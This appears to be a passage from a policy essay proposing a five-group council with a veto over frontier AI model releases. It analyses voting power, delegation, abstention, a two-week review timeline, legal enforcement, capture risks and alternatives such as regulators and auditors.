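The share of power is the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a group is decisive. The evaluators are decisive when the groups voting with them have between 21 and 50 votes. All six pairs of other groups meet this condition, as do two sets of three (customers and investors with either staff or the panel). The evaluators are therefore decisive in eight combinations. Adding up the decisive combinations for each of the five groups gives 28, so the evaluators' share is about 29 per cent.

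In this case, each group's power is close to its weight. The evaluators can block a release with any two other groups. Without the evaluators, staff and the panel must agree and also win over customers or investors.

But the evaluators and the panel together have only 50 votes, one too few to block a release. They probably have the least to gain from a release, yet they could not stop one that staff, customers and investors all wanted. Letting 50 votes block a release would solve this. Each group's share of power would stay the same, but the number of combinations of groups that could block a release would rise from 14 to 18, out of 32. The index measures only how the groups divide power, so a designer has to check separately how hard it is to block a release.

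The extra vote also changes which mistakes the council makes. Suppose the evaluators judge a model correctly 80 per cent of the time, each of the other groups does so 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If blocking takes 51 votes, the council stops 77 per cent of dangerous models and lets through 86 per cent of safe ones. If blocking takes 50, it stops 86 per cent of dangerous models and lets through 77 per cent of safe ones. Delaying a safe model is usually easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, so 50 seems the better choice for models that have already crossed a danger threshold. The examples below keep the 51-vote rule, so a tie releases the model.

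### If two groups lend their votes to the evaluators

Members of the customer and investor groups might well find the test results hard to follow and lend their votes to someone who understands them. If only the customers lend their votes to the evaluators, the evaluators cast 45 votes and have half of the power, but they still need one other group. If the investors also lend theirs, the evaluators cast 60 votes and decide alone. Staff and the panel, which each had 21 per cent of the power before any votes were lent, then have none, although each still has 20 votes.

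The council's accuracy would hardly change in the example above. It would be right 80 per cent of the time about both dangerous and safe models, because the evaluators are right that often about each. A large electorate would lose much more accuracy, because it has far more independent judgements to pool.

The bigger problem for the council is that it loses its defence against a bad evaluator. Before the delegation, staff, the panel and one other group could together block a developer that had won over the evaluators, but afterwards nobody could. Capping the votes one member can hold at 50 would prevent this, because either customers or investors could lend their votes to the evaluators, but not both.

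### If two groups do not vote

In the blockchain organisations that PolicyEd describes, delegates took part in only about a third of votes. If the customers' and investors' members voted as rarely, and their absences were independent, both would miss about 44 per cent of the council's decisions. The other three groups would then have 70 votes between them, and the result could depend on whether the rule counts all votes or only votes cast.

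| Groups that vote to block | Votes for and against blocking | If 51 of all 100 votes block | If more than half of votes cast block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, staff and panel | 70 to 0 | Block | Block |
| Evaluators and panel | 50 to 20 | Release | Block |
| Staff and panel | 40 to 30 | Release | Block |
| Evaluators only | 30 to 40 | Release | Release |

When the rule counts all 100 votes, the three remaining groups must be unanimous to block a release. An absence has the same effect as a vote for the release, so it helps the developer.

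Counting only votes cast removes that advantage, but it could let the customers block a release with 15 votes if nobody else voted. The charter could therefore require both a majority of votes cast and at least 40 votes for blocking. Any two of the three largest groups could still meet that minimum if the customers and investors were absent.

### Two weeks from notice to vote

The council could reach a decision in 14 days.

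| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The institute reports that the model exceeds the threshold, and the developer notifies the council |
| 1 | Council members and their technical staff get the test results and supervised access to the model |
| 2–9 | Two evaluators test the system that customers would use |
| 10 | The evaluators submit separate reports |
| 12 | The developer replies |
| 13 | Members question the evaluators and the developer |
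| 14 | Members vote, and an independent inspector certifies the result |

The developer could start the process while still finishing its own tests, so the vote might delay the release by less than two weeks. If the developer changed the model in a way that might affect the risk, the 14 days would start again.

**Evidence.** Two developers have already promised the kind of access this scheme requires. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive promised independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, and that OpenAI's made the same pledge within hours. But those developers would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Under this scheme, the council would hire the evaluators with money from a levy on developers. The developer would also estimate how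 much a delay would harm patients and other users, because members might otherwise see only evidence of danger.

**Recall.** Staff, customers and investors could replace their council members at any time, but a new member would not take over until after any pending vote. Otherwise managers could press staff to replace a member who was about to vote to block a release. A group that had lent its votes to another could take them back until voting closed. Nobody would elect the public panel, so 200 new people would replace it each year, and the panel could vote out its council member before its year ended.

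**Conflicts of interest.** The investors' member must own shares in the developer, and the staff member probably does. Neither could trade until the decision was public. The evaluators' member would have to come from an organisation that had not tested the model, so that they would not be judging their own organisation's work.

Members would also need protection from dismissal. Cohen and Suzor recall that Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the people on it, and that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of ownership. The developer should not be able to close the council, and should need a referee's approval to dismiss or demote the staff member during their term and for two years afterwards.

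**Emergencies.** If defenders needed a model quickly during an attack, the developer could act within limits that the public panel set each year. For example, the panel might allow it to give an unapproved model to named hospitals for seven days but never to publish the weights. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a similar division, in which citizens would set the bounds before an emergency and judge afterwards whether officials acted legitimately.

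**Tabulation.** The inspector's main job would be to establish who holds the votes, since adding up the votes of five groups is easy. If the customers lent their 15 votes to the evaluators on day 3 and took them back on day 13, the evaluators would cast only their own 30 on day 14. The inspector would need a dated, signed instruction for each change and would confirm it directly with the group that signed it. The certificate would list how each group voted, and the developer could not release the model without it.

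### Making a block hold

The council needs a right that it can enforce within days, so the charter should give it its own right to sue, based on facts that a court can check quickly, such as the institute's finding and the inspector's certificate. A public benefit corporation's general purpose would give the council little help. At a listed company, Variant notes, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth can sue over that purpose, and they can win a court order but no money. No court has held such a company to its mission in the 15 years since the first law creating them.

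A company can also get around its charter. In 2024 a Delaware court let the advertising company The Trade Desk move to Nevada on a simple majority vote, because the two-thirds requirement in its charter did not mention such a move. A merger or a move to another state should therefore require the council's consent. The developer could also transfer the model to a subsidiary or business partner that the charter does not bind, so the block must apply to them too.

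Council members need as much protection as the veto they hold. After Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, the new company, Magnum, decided that the independent directors with authority over Ben & Jerry's social mission no longer qualified, and removed them. The dispute is still in court, but the directors have already lost their seats. In this scheme, the developer could not set the qualifications for council members or decide whether someone met them.

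Because a court cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, the developer could also deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it released a model despite a block. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. A government could also buy only from developers that obeyed their councils. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a similar condition for federal contracts. To qualify, developers would have to adopt one of a few model constitutions, documents stating the values a model should follow, chosen by randomly selected citizens.

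### Overseers do not pay for delay

The evaluators and the public panel could block a useful model without losing any money, while patients waited for a better diagnosis and the developer lost sales. The evaluators and the panel would also get more blame for approving a disaster than for delaying a cure, since few people would know which patients the delay had harmed.

A delay would hurt customers and investors, which is a reason to include them despite their conflicts of interest. A block should also lapse after 60 days unless the council votes to renew it, so that members have to keep justifying a long delay. They should give written reasons each time. Cohen and Suzor argue that the OpenAI board failed in 2023 partly because it didn't clearly explain why it dismissed Sam Altman, which made the decision seem arbitrary.

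A short delay may cost little compared with the risk. Suppose 14 days cost the developer and its users a total of $700 million, and an accident would do $500 billion of damage to everyone else. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than 0.14 percentage points. Council members could rarely measure such a small change, so they can't decide individual cases with this calculation. It does suggest that two weeks of scrutiny is reasonable for models near the top of the risk scale and wasteful for most others.

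Variant also cites research showing that companies controlled by foundations are about as profitable as similar investor-owned companies, take less risk and survive longer. This is some evidence that control by people without a financial stake need not ruin a business. But few of those companies were in a race like the one between AI developers, where a few weeks can matter.

### A developer could capture its overseers

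Under the 51-vote rule, a developer could avoid a block with the support of only the evaluators and staff, who together hold 50 votes. If 50 votes could block a release, the developer would need the support of at least three groups, which is another argument for the lower threshold.

The evaluators are the most valuable target, and developers may influence who qualifies as an evaluator. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. 李's Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, adds that the body would set up a system for accrediting independent auditors. If the council relied on that accreditation, developers would help decide who could cast its largest block of votes. The council should use a list of evaluators that someone else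 maintains, such as a government institute or a university consortium.

Staff might be harder to capture than their salaries suggest. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees at leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. But these employees chose to sign, so their views are weak evidence of how most staff at one developer would vote if a release could raise the value of their own shares. Electing the staff member by secret ballot would at least protect employees who disagreed with their managers.

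### Rivals may not wait

If a competitor released a similar model three weeks later, blocking the release would delay the danger by only three weeks. The block would also take sales and influence away from the developer that had accepted outside oversight, which would discourage other developers from accepting it.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag and leave only when they don't trust the others to stay. If AI developers are in this position, each would rather slow down with the others than gain a short lead, but needs proof that its rivals are slowing down too. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by a developer cannot reassure its rivals, let alone a foreign government, and propose that an independent citizens' assembly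 do so instead. A certificate from a council that the developer does not control could provide some of the same reassurance.

This reply depends on every serious competitor valuing a shared slowdown more than a lead. If one of them prefers to race whatever the others do, it will use proof that they are waiting only to judge how far ahead it can get. Several developers could accept the same council, so that blocking a release would not favour one of them over another, but any developer that stayed out could still release its model.

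The council should be able to treat a rival's release as new evidence and vote early on whether to lift its block, but it should not be required to lift it. OpenAI's safety framework, which Variant quotes, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If such a release automatically lifted the council's block, the public would have only as much protection as the least careful developer chose to provide.

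Even a three-week delay could have some value. Hospitals could use the time to fix the weaknesses the tests had revealed, and the rival would decide whether to release its own model knowing that a council had judged a similar one too dangerous.

### The public never chose the council

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits. Critics could fairly say the same about this council. Most of its votes belong to groups the public did not elect, and the 200 people on its panel represent the public only because they were chosen at random. If the panel members all came from one country, people elsewhere would have even less reason to accept their decisions.

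Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is good evidence that Americans want some outside check, but the respondents were not choosing between this council and other ways of setting standards.

The council's best claim to authority is that its power is narrow. It could only delay a release, and only for a model that an independent institute had placed above a published threshold. A legislature could overrule it at any time. Without the council, the developer's own managers would usually make the decision, and they would have no more public authorisation than the council's members. This argument would not justify giving the council general control over a developer's products or research. Drawing members from many countries would also strengthen the council's claim to authority, although a fair lottery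 across them would be slow and expensive to arrange.

Overseers who were elected, or appointed by politicians, would have a clearer mandate, but they would also be exposed to influence from a government that wanted faster development. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. Under the Sanders bill, a president with that view could nominate commissioners who would never vote to block anything.

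### Comparison with experts, auditors and a regulator

A developer or legislature could also rely on an appointed expert body, outside auditors or a regulator. The judgements in the table are rough because most of these bodies are new or do not yet exist.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-group council | About two weeks | Uneven, so it depends on hired staff | To five groups, most of which can replace their members | Can block a release under the charter |
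| Appointed expert body | Days | High | To whoever appoints it | Depends on its terms |
| Outside auditors | Days or weeks, depending on access | High in testing | Mainly to whoever hires them | Can report but not block |
| Regulator | Probably weeks or months | Depends on pay and funding | To elected officials and the courts | Can block if the law allows it |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an appointed body, can halt a release without first consulting five groups. It would probably also be better and quicker than the council at judging whether a safeguard works. But outsiders cannot replace its members, and experts have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. The council represents more interests in that decision, though it takes longer and could reach a muddled compromise.

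Auditors are the easiest to introduce, because a developer can hire them without changing its charter. The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic standards body would set rules for audits and incident reports. Its founders model it on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US stockbrokers. Austin objects that self-regulation works at FINRA because the SEC oversees it, and no equivalent agency would oversee the AI body. An auditor's warning can still have a large effect if customers or insurers act on it. Under the five-group scheme, the warning would also start a vote that could stop the release.

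A regulator could bind every developer in its territory, including those that would never create a special share, so it is the best answer to the problem of rivals. But US regulators do not yet have the necessary powers. Just Security reports that the California and New York laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose their models' capabilities but do not let regulators halt a release. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

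OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should come next. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework and a stronger CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

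If Congress adopted something like Anthropic's plan, a council would have less reason to repeat the regulator's tests. It could focus on models that met the legal minimum but still carried a risk that the affected groups might not accept. Until then, a developer that wants an outside check on its riskiest releases has to create one itself. An expert committee with the power to halt a release would be quicker to set up than a five-group council. The developer could start with the committee and give outside groups the right to elect some of its members once there was a trustworthy way to run the elections.
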